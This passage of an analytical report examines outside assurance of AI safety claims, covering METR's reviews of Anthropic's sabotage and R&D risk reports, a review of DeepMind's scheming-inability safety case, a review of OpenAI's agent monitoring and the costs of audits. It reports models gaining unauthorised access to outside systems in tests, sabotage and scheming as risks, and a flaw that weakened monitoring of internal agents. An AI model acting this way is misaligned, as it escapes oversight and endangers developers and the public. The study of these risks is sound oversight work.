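Let *p* be the probability, in the reader's view, that a developer's claim is false. Let *a* be the share of true claims the assessor approves, and *b* the share of false ones. After a favourable opinion, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is false as

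*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

The next table starts with a 30% chance that the claim is false. Both assessors approve 95% of true claims, but the strict one approves 20% of false claims and the lenient one approves 80%.

| Chance that the claim is false | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Before any opinion | 30% | 30% |
| After a favourable opinion | 8% | 27% |
| After an unfavourable opinion | 87% | 63% |

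A well-informed reader doesn't see less risk on average. The strict assessor gives a favourable opinion 72.5% of the time, which lowers the reader's risk estimate to 8%, and an unfavourable one 27.5% of the time, which raises it to 87%. The weighted average is the original 30%. Experiments that show readers only favourable opinions will therefore tend to find that assurance reduces perceived risk, even if every reader responds perfectly.

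The same reasoning can justify more suspicion of products without a label. Suppose half of all developers hire the strict assessor, whether or not their claims are true, and those who receive an unfavourable opinion keep it secret. The chance that a claim is false is then 42% when no opinion appears, up from 30%. In a market like this, the lower trust in unlabelled systems that de Almeida and colleagues observed might be sound, though it would be unfair to a small developer that couldn't afford an audit.

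False reassurance means a reader worries less than the evidence justifies. This can happen when the reader mistakes a lenient assessor for a strict one. The reader then believes there is an 8% chance that the claim is false when the correct figure is 27%.

In Gujarat, ordinary audits put 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while backchecks put 59% over it. A clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, another 52% of all plants broke it but had clean reports, and these made up 56% of the plants with clean reports. For someone who knew nothing else about a plant, a clean report should have lowered the estimated chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%.

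Readers can also go wrong by drawing a conclusion about something the assessor didn't examine. They may be right to believe that an AI system protects their data but wrong to infer that its diagnoses are accurate. Likewise, a reader might accept an assessor's correct finding that a developer's safeguards block 98% of requests for malicious software, but then be far too optimistic about whether the model is safe to release.

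### What a study would have to measure

To identify false reassurance, researchers need to know whether the claims are true. They could build test cases from safeguards with known failure rates and have assessors with known error rates examine them. Readers would estimate the probability that each claim was false, before and after seeing the assessors' opinion. They would also estimate the probability of a specific harm, which would show whether they had treated a narrow opinion as a general judgement of safety.

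The researchers could then score the estimates. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. A lower score is better. In the example above, readers who see a favourable opinion from the lenient assessor would on average score as follows:

| How the reader treats the opinion | Stated chance that the claim is false | Average score |
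|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% | 0.196 |
| Knows that the assessor is lenient | 27% | 0.195 |
| Thinks that the assessor is strict | 8% | 0.228 |

The lenient opinion hardly helps a reader who understands it, and a reader who overrates it would be better off not having seen it. Researchers who measured only trust would find the largest effect in the reader who overrates the opinion, and might count this as a success for assurance.

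Some readers should receive unfavourable or qualified opinions, and others should see only the test results, without an opinion. The last group would show whether people respond to the assessor's opinion or only to the evidence behind it.

A modest change to the hiring experiment would test whether participants trust the verifying colleague's check without using their own judgement. The researchers could make half of the recommendations clearly wrong and see whether verification increases reliance on the bad recommendations as much as on the good ones. They would also need to tell participants how often the colleague catches such errors, because trusting the check could still be reasonable if the colleague missed very few.

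### Boards and regulators

The people in these experiments differ greatly from those who decide whether an advanced AI model is safe enough to release. Gauch and Quick's investors spent less than seven minutes on the task and earned 90 pence, with a possible bonus of 30 pence. A company's board can question the assessor, ask for the full report and order more tests. A regulator may employ specialists who understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance.

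Expertise might therefore reduce false reassurance, but the German bankers were professionals too and apparently paid little attention to the strength of the opinion. Boards may also want to accept a favourable opinion without much scrutiny, for instance if delaying a release would be expensive.

Investors and regulators also face different decisions. A private investor who is wrong about one company can lose only the money put into it, and may own shares in many others. A regulator who is wrong about a dangerous model may expose the public to harm, and so has reason to object even when a fault is unlikely. For example, if missing a fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for objecting is a 10% chance of a fault.

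A favourable opinion from the strict assessor lowers a starting risk of 30% to 8%, so the regulator can accept the claim. The same opinion from the lenient assessor lowers it only to 27%, so the regulator should still object. Someone who considered both errors equally bad would accept the claim in either case, so mistaking the lenient assessor for the strict one wouldn't change their decision.

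## Have outside reviewers of AI safety claims been more cautious than the developers?

Outside reviewers have assessed developers' safety claims in only a few cases. They have usually agreed with the developer about the level of risk but been less convinced by the developer's evidence. These findings are directly about AI developers and come mainly from the reviewers' own published reviews. They cover the reviewers' judgements, not those of people who read the reviews.

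### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In most of the cases, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Some of these reports deal with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own in pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025.

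In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It graded each claim separately on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed with the claim, so it could accept a conclusion while faulting the argument for it. METR agreed that each of nine routes to sabotage added little risk, but only mostly agreed with two of the three general claims behind that judgement. It thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed dangerous aims.

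Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, some test data and written answers to questions. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had completed only one interview when it published.

The published versions understate how much the two sides originally disagreed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. Anthropic had also told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report.

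METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned aims from Anthropic's assessment. It also thought Anthropic had given very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that an assessor wouldn't have had before the release.

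METR most clearly separated a developer's conclusion from its evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the claim, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and months of public use. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

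That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% chance. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a higher answer, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, which METR (2026) listed as a significant issue in the original version of its review. METR also noted that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

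By August 2026 Anthropic had itself become more cautious, raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Anthropic Raises Its Frontier AI Risk Rating by One Level* (2026, in Japanese). METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

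The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

| Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's conclusion |
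|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, 2025 pilot | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, answers to questions, one interview | Reviewed the text; made no changes | Agreed, with reservations |
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor point | Agreed, with reservations |
| R&D risk, February 2026 | Report, supplement with survey questions and monitoring results | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
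| Misalignment risk, August 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the method, by Mowshowitz's summary |
| R&D risk, August 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could say so | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

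### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A review of a Google DeepMind safety case went further and narrowed the developer's claim. In 2025 DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that Gemini didn't have that combination.

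*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, relying on documents that DeepMind had published. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with it.

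The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that involves tracing each claim to its supporting argument and evidence and looking for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the claim if left unanswered. Each member of the team first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked its logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases" against central parts of the argument. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe.

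The reviewers found that DeepMind had left out much of what they needed to judge the claim:

- **Purpose.** They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- **Harm.** DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". The reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
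- **System.** The claim might cover only the model, or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- **Setting.** "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- **Duration.** DeepMind didn't say what would make the safety case invalid, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.
- **Hazards.** DeepMind had published no systematic analysis of what could go wrong, how serious it would be, or which precautions it would therefore need.

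They also challenged the assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

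The reviewers judged that the test results moderately confirmed that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks such stealth in real use. They rated the evidence about the model's awareness of its situation the same way. In their view, DeepMind had shown that the model did poorly on a particular set of tests, which is much less than showing that it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

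The reviewers did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous, and they gave no estimate of the risk. They called the safety case unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. They also held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may have been too strict if DeepMind meant it as research. Reviewers who set out to defeat an argument will nearly always find objections, so the number they found means little. Their specific objections are more useful because readers can check them, for instance by confirming that the safety case doesn't define severe harm.

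Barrett and colleagues' review looks much harsher than METR's, but the two reviews covered partly different questions. METR assessed both whether Anthropic had proved its claim and whether the claim was probably true. Barrett and colleagues focused mostly on whether Anthropic had proved it, and METR was often critical on that point too.

### Outside findings that reach the public through the developer

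Sometimes only the developer reports that an outside reviewer agreed. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its model remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and that outside testing by METR "was consistent with this conclusion". This counts as a weak agreement, because a test result can be consistent with a claim without the tester endorsing it.

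METR's warning in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold doesn't necessarily contradict this. The later review drew on more internal information and examined a report that also covered an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes, so the two judgements may have used different criteria.

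Readers may see little of an outside assessor's judgement, as a review of OpenAI shows. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose any redactions OpenAI made to it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

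METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gives METR's own judgement, so it can't show whether METR was more cautious than a developer about the same claim.

### Grading the developers' safety frameworks

Outside reviewers have also graded what developers have promised to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

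The researchers also calculated that a developer matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. That score would still fall far short of the benchmark, partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit.

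Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appeared in a developer's framework, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A vague framework would score badly even if the company was careful, and excellent rules would score well even if the company ignored them. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a developer's models are dangerous. The grades also aren't assurance opinions, because no developer had claimed to meet the 65 criteria, so there was no claim to accept or reject.

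The ratings help explain why reviewers find safety claims hard to confirm. If a developer hasn't said how much risk it would accept, reviewers have no benchmark for deciding whether the risk is low enough.

### When caution reflects missing access

An outsider may give a more cautious verdict simply because it has seen less. Suppose a safety claim initially has a 20% chance of being false. The developer publishes a test that 95% of true claims pass, but so do 50% of false ones. It also runs a stricter test in private, which 95% of true claims and only 20% of false ones pass. If the model passes both, and the tests err independently, the two sides should reach different estimates:

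| | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| Outsider, who knows about the published pass | 12% |
| Developer, who knows about both passes | 3% |

Even though neither side has made a mistake or found a fault in the model, a regulator who objects once the risk reaches 10% would object if they relied on the outsider's estimate but accept the claim if they relied on the developer's.

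An outsider without access can also underestimate the risk. If the model had failed the private test, the developer should put the chance that the claim is false at 68%, while an outsider who didn't know about the test would still put it at 12%.

METR's exchanges with developers have both eased and raised its concerns. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop some objections and downgrade another from significant to minor. But METR also learned that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which made it slightly more suspicious of the others. The 2025 exchange about training pressure uncovered a problem that the developer had missed.

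Even preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can reveal more risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. While assembling records for METR, the company found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

Assessors also have to decide how to treat evidence that a developer withholds. Buck, who works at Redwood Research and posts on the forum LessWrong under that name, describes the dilemma. If assessors fill the gap with their best guess, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from staying silent. If they mark the developer down, their rating no longer shows what they believe, and the developer can dismiss it as ignorant. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, initially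 gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

An assessor can partly solve this problem by making a well-informed best guess, because a developer's silence is evidence about its security. Imagine four developers whose security deserves scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If an assessor gives every silent developer the average, 60, the two worst will stay silent. An assessor who realises this will lower the score for silence to 40, the average of those two. The developer that deserves 50 now gains by disclosing, which leaves only the worst one silent. In practice, though, good developers may also keep their security arrangements secret, since publishing them could help attackers. The assessor then can't tell how much of the silence is due to poor security.

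Giving assessors private access avoids some of this guesswork, but leaves readers with conclusions they can't fully check. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", meaning only that a conclusion depends on facts the report doesn't state. He applies the term to METR's reviews of the sabotage reports, but not to the review of DeepMind's safety case. Readers can follow the DeepMind review using public evidence, but the reviewers may have objected to gaps that DeepMind could have filled. METR could ask Anthropic to fill such gaps, but it couldn't publish the answers to its 2025 questionnaire.

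Assessors can reduce the problem by disclosing how much their conclusions depend on hidden material. METR, for example, said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions about Opus 4.6. Assessors should also distinguish between being unable to check a claim and finding, after checking, that the risk is higher than the developer claims. METR's separate grades for information and agreement make this distinction fairly clear, whereas a single overall rating would hide it.

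### Why the cases can't settle the question

These cases are too few and too similar to show how outside assessors behave in general. METR conducted every full review of Anthropic's claims, often returning to the same arguments. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, also worked on both of the most critical sources, the framework ratings and the DeepMind review.

Developers also largely decide which claims outsiders can examine in depth. A company that expects an embarrassing verdict can decline a review, which would make reviewers seem to agree with developers more often than they should. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an outside review but hadn't used it when the company published its August report. Anthropic also had the power to veto three of METR's reviews, and a vetoed review would never have appeared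 in the table. There is no sign that Anthropic vetoed any, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions about Opus 4's sabotage risk during publication review.

Nobody randomly assigned similar claims to insiders and outsiders, or asked some reviewers for an opinion and others only for a description, as Boyle did with internal auditors. An outsider's extra caution could therefore come from independence, having to state a conclusion, weaker access or a stricter standard of proof. We also can't tell from these cases whose judgement was more accurate, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is compatible with both a very low risk and a somewhat higher one.

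More cases are likely soon. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November, though he thinks the terms fall short of what Sam Altman had promised. The new reviews will be easier to interpret if the developers disclose which requests for access they refused.

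## What do developers and their staff expect outside assurance to cost them?

Outside assurance brings a developer fees and delays, puts some of its secrets at risk, and creates documents that opponents may use against it in court. The staff whose work the assessor examines can expect to lose time, some control over how others describe that work, and perhaps some standing in the company. These drawbacks are separate from how much risk the assessor or the reader sees, but they affect whether a developer allows an assessment and how far its staff cooperate.

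The measured costs come from audits of American companies' financial controls. For AI developers, the evidence consists of arguments, public pledges and the terms on which they have given outsiders access. The evidence about staff also comes from auditing, so resistance inside AI developers is inferred from another field.

### Expectations of a public internal audit report

In *The Need for an Internal Auditor Report to External Stakeholders*, Archambeault, DeZoort and Holt considered what would happen if companies had to report publicly on their internal audit. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 financial analysts, audit committee members, internal auditors and policymakers. Chambers (2019), in *Exposing Internal Audit's Work*, lists the benefits they identified: investors would better understand what internal audit does, auditors might work more diligently, and companies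 might spend more on internal audit. The costs were greater legal exposure, extra reporting expense, and the chance that investors wouldn't know how to use the information.

These lists combine the interviews with earlier research, so they aren't a count of what the interviewees said. The interviewees came from groups that write, oversee or use such reports, not from the employees whose work internal audit examines. This may be why the listed costs fall on the company or the reader and don't include employees' time or reputation.

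The proposed report would have described internal audit's staffing, responsibilities, reporting lines, activities and resources. An assurance opinion would probably create more legal exposure, because it commits the assessor to a conclusion that may turn out to be wrong.

Chambers, a former inspector general of an American federal agency, supports telling investors how strong a company's internal audit is but opposes publishing what it finds. He thinks published findings could reveal trade secrets, expansion plans and weaknesses in computer security. At his agency, which routinely published audit results, a senior official told him of suspected problems in several areas but added, "I would never ask you to look at them. Your reports are public." This is one man's recollection, and because the official objected to publication, the same official might have welcomed a private opinion.

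Companies have objected even to having an internal auditor. In 2013 NASDAQ proposed requiring companies to maintain an internal audit unit. *The Internal Audit Function* reports that the comment letters were overwhelmingly negative, mostly because of the cost, the demands on employees' time, and the overlap with the external audit. The article attributes some of the criticism to managers' inexperience with the different aims of internal and external audit. That inexperience could explain the complaint about overlap, but not the one about employees' time.

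### Predicted and reported costs of control audits

Much better figures exist for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, a company's managers must assess its controls over financial reporting, and at many companies an independent auditor must then attest to that assessment. Independent assurance of an AI developer would be similar, although financial auditors have settled standards to work with.

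Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance professionals, repeatedly asked companies what they expected to spend on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. The 2004 answers were mainly predictions because the first control audits weren't complete until early 2005, according to *Ask FERF Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance*. Accounting Today's *Survey Section 404 Could Cost Big Companies* reports that companies in an earlier FEI survey expected the work to take only 6,000 hours, including outsiders' time.

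| FEI survey | Average hours worked by the company's own staff | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, January 2004 | 12,265 | $1.93 million |
| Predicted, July 2004 | 25,668 | $3.14 million |
| Reported, March 2005 | 26,758 | $4.36 million |

The predictions come from Treasury & Risk's *Sarbox Costs Revised Up* (2004). The reported hours come from CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive*, and the reported cost comes from Accounting Today's *FEI Survey SOX 404 Compliance Costs Up 39 Percent*.

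The 39% overrun between the last two surveys probably overstates how far companies underestimated their costs. Companies in the July survey had average revenues of $2.5 billion, according to the finance magazine CFO, while those in the final survey averaged $5 billion, and larger companies pay more. Even so, average staff hours rose by only 4%. By the summer of 2004 companies seem to have estimated their own staff's work fairly well, but they still underestimated what outsiders would charge. Spending on consultants, software and other suppliers rose by 66%, to $1.72 million, and the extra fees for auditors rose by 58%, to $1.30 million.

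Companies in the July survey expected internal auditors to do only 27.4% of the internal work. Other employees would do the rest, about 18,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine people.

Much of this effort went into the managers' own assessment. They would have had to document and test the company's controls even if no outsider had checked the result, so these totals overstate the cost of attestation.

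### What the attestation itself adds

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), comes closer to isolating that cost. GAO studied companies that had been exempt from attestation because of their size or age. These companies already had to assess their own controls, so the main change when they lost the exemption was that an auditor had to check the assessment.

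In GAO's sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year that attestation began. They had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors to examine their controls early, and they rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO cautions that the sample doesn't represent American companies in general. The figures also leave out staff time, the burden that staff feel most directly, and GAO notes that companies may not fully record the hours employees spend answering auditors and finding documents.

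The first companies to have their controls audited paid more. GAO cites a study in which fees rose by over 50% for companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for those already covered. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony by a professor who favours looser rules, reports that recent annual budgets average $1.6 million and 11,800 hours. Those hours are less than half the staff time that companies reported in 2005, although the samples differ. The first developers to undergo AI assurance will probably also pay more than later ones, because they and their assessors will have to work out the criteria and procedures as they go.

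Costs may rise again if assessors keep asking for more. An audit committee member told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing one company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that its fees had grown from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the audit regulator's changing demands, but the regulator's officials said the standard hadn't changed since 2007. By contrast, surveys by the consulting firm Protiviti found internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023.

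Companies that oppose the rule tend to cite much larger increases than GAO's median. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company predicted that attestation would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The chief executive of the dermatology company Arcutis said that its auditor fees had roughly doubled and that it had spent $11 million on compliance so far, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. These claims may well be accurate, since attestation is proportionally more expensive for small companies. But the companies with the largest bills have the most reason to speak up, so their experience is a poor guide to the typical cost.

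Audits may also lead companies to do less research. Allen (2025) testified that control audits may reduce investment in innovation at young companies, and GAO cites a study in which companies spent more on research and development after Congress relaxed the rules. A small AI developer might face the same trade-off, whereas a large one could easily afford both audits and research. Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a basic AI audit is $600,000, about 0.12% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty starts.

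### Secrets, lawsuits and delay at AI developers

Large developers probably have more to fear from leaks, lawsuits and delays than from fees. Charnock and colleagues, who work at research organisations and universities, consider each of these worries in their case for embedded assessments. They think the benefits can far outweigh the drawbacks if the terms are careful. They support this with argument and practice in other industries, but don't estimate the drawbacks in hours or dollars.

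An evaluator who works in a developer's offices could overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how its engineers get better results from their models. Some of this knowledge isn't written down, so a rule against copying files wouldn't protect it. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, giving them company laptops, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They argue that evaluators under strict enough rules could in some respects be less likely to pass on secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. The comparison is fair, but evaluators still add to the number of people who know the secrets.

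But embedding can also prevent some leaks. A remote tester often needs login details that travel over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. Testing in a supervised room in the developer's building may therefore be safer than remote testing with equally deep access.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. In its presentation *Managing Internal Audit and Investigations* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn advises that these may include internal audit reports, because legal privilege generally doesn't cover audit work. Privilege may cover a request for legal advice about whether to carry out an audit or what its findings mean. Hiring an outsider doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which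 a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

But this also means a developer's own records of a safety problem may be open to discovery whether or not an outsider has seen them. The extra legal risk from outside assurance comes mainly from problems that nobody inside had found or written down. A developer that avoids assurance for this reason reduces its legal risk by staying ignorant of faults that may still harm people.

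Charnock and colleagues point out that as long as assessments are voluntary, careful developers that agree to them may face embarrassment and lawsuits that less careful ones escape. A legal duty like the one in Illinois reduces this disadvantage by applying to every large developer. Doing well in an assessment may also help a developer in court, since California's new law lets a commissioned audit count as evidence in lawsuits over harm.

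Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will largely have to accept the risk of unwelcome findings, because assessments are meant to look for them. They suggest letting developers check reports for errors and publish a reply where they disagree. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such contracts would make developers more willing to take part, but would also let them suppress bad results, so readers would learn much less from the good ones.

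Delays can cost AI developers more than they cost companies having their financial controls audited, because a control audit follows the financial year, while an assessment of a new model may hold up its release. Evaluators may also need vetting, equipment, supervised rooms and escorts, and arranging these takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers already do much of this for new employees, and that standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would save time. They expect the burden to be relatively greater for evaluators, because few organisations can do the work.

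An incident can cause longer delays than an assessment. OpenAI reported that the attack on Hugging Face "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment might prevent a similar incident. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting would make Anthropic's systems misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents and become much less likely to monitor it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

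An assessment that costs *C* pays for itself if it reduces the probability of an incident costing *L* by more than *C*/*L*. With invented figures of $1 million for the assessment and $100 million for the incident, the reduction would have to be more than one percentage point. A developer knows *C* fairly well beforehand but can only guess how much an assessment will reduce the risk.

### What staff stand to lose

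The 2005 figures allow a rough guess at how much staff time an assessment might take. Companies' employees worked 26,758 hours on average, and outside auditors, consultants and suppliers worked 8,340, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. METR's pilot at Anthropic involved one evaluator for three weeks, or about 120 working hours. At the same ratio, Anthropic's staff would have worked nearly 400 hours. The true figure could be much lower, because the 2005 hours included preparing documents that companies needed anyway. It could be higher if a safety team had to reconstruct records it had never kept.

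Staff may also have to change how they work so that an outsider can check their work. Cunningham argues that Sarbanes-Oxley led companies to design controls that are easy to audit but not necessarily effective, and that auditors spend so long documenting controls that they neglect difficult accounting judgements. A safety team could face similar pressure to run tests that anyone can repeat and score, and to spend less time on open-ended searches for unexpected failures. Cunningham's argument draws partly on what practitioners report, and he testified in support of bills that would relax the audit rules. The opposite effect is also possible. In a survey cited by GAO, 14 biotechnology executives thought that attestation had improved their companies' controls.

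Staff also lose some control over how readers see their work when an outsider writes the report. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer the right to check facts or redact secrets, so an engineer who thought a report misrepresented her tests would have to persuade whoever handled the company's response.

### Stigma and resistance

Research on internal auditors gives some idea of when people resist an assessor's findings. Eulerich, Kremin and colleagues (2021) asked in *Internal Audit Stigma Impairs Internal Audit Outcomes* whether a poor opinion of the profession makes its work less effective. Others have long compared internal auditors to "corporate police", who look for failures instead of helping the business.

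Eulerich and colleagues surveyed 124 internal auditors in the United States, almost all in the public sector, and 113 heads of internal audit in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Auditors who thought that others looked down on their profession were less likely to report that colleagues carried out their recommendations. In the American survey, they were also more likely to say that someone had pressured them to change or suppress findings. The link with pressure (a regression coefficient of 0.57) was more than three times as strong as the link with recommendations being carried out (−0.16), with both answers on seven-point scales.

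If the pressure came from the people being audited, that would suggest they cared a good deal about how auditors described their work. But the survey didn't ask who had applied the pressure, and the answers reflect only what auditors believed. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an auditor whose colleagues keep rejecting her advice may well conclude that they look down on her profession.

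To test the direction of causation, the researchers ran an experiment with 65 business students. Each student read an invented press release that listed internal auditing as either a prestigious profession or a dull and declining one. The student then played a manager deciding whether to postpone a factory's maintenance shutdown. After choosing, the student received an internal auditor's report recommending the opposite.

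Of the students who had read that the profession was prestigious, 71% followed the auditor by changing their decision, compared with 43% of those who had read that it was dull (*p* = 0.011). The second group also said they relied less on the auditor's report. There was no statistically significant difference in how valuable the two groups found the report, although the study's abstract says stigma made it seem less valuable.

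The evidence is weaker than the published *p*-values suggest. The two percentages match 25 students out of 35 and 13 out of 30. A standard two-tailed test on those numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.022, twice the published one, so the researchers seem to have used one-tailed tests. If they used them throughout, the results on reliance, influence and willingness to follow recommendations would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in two-tailed tests.

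The experiment tested whether people accept an auditor's advice, not whether they object to having their own work examined. The stigma concerned the auditors, so the experiment can't show whether staff lose standing when an assessor finds fault with them. The most relevant implication for AI developers is that engineers may reject sound findings from evaluators they don't respect. Evaluators with a strong technical reputation might meet less resistance, even when their findings are unwelcome.

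Resistance wasn't the norm in the American survey either. On average, the auditors neither agreed nor disagreed that their profession had a poor reputation. They reported little pressure to change their findings and said that colleagues generally acted on their suggestions. A good reputation evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the heads of internal audit in the German-speaking countries thought that others held them in fairly high regard but found that colleagues weren't especially likely to use their recommendations.

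### What developers say and what they allow

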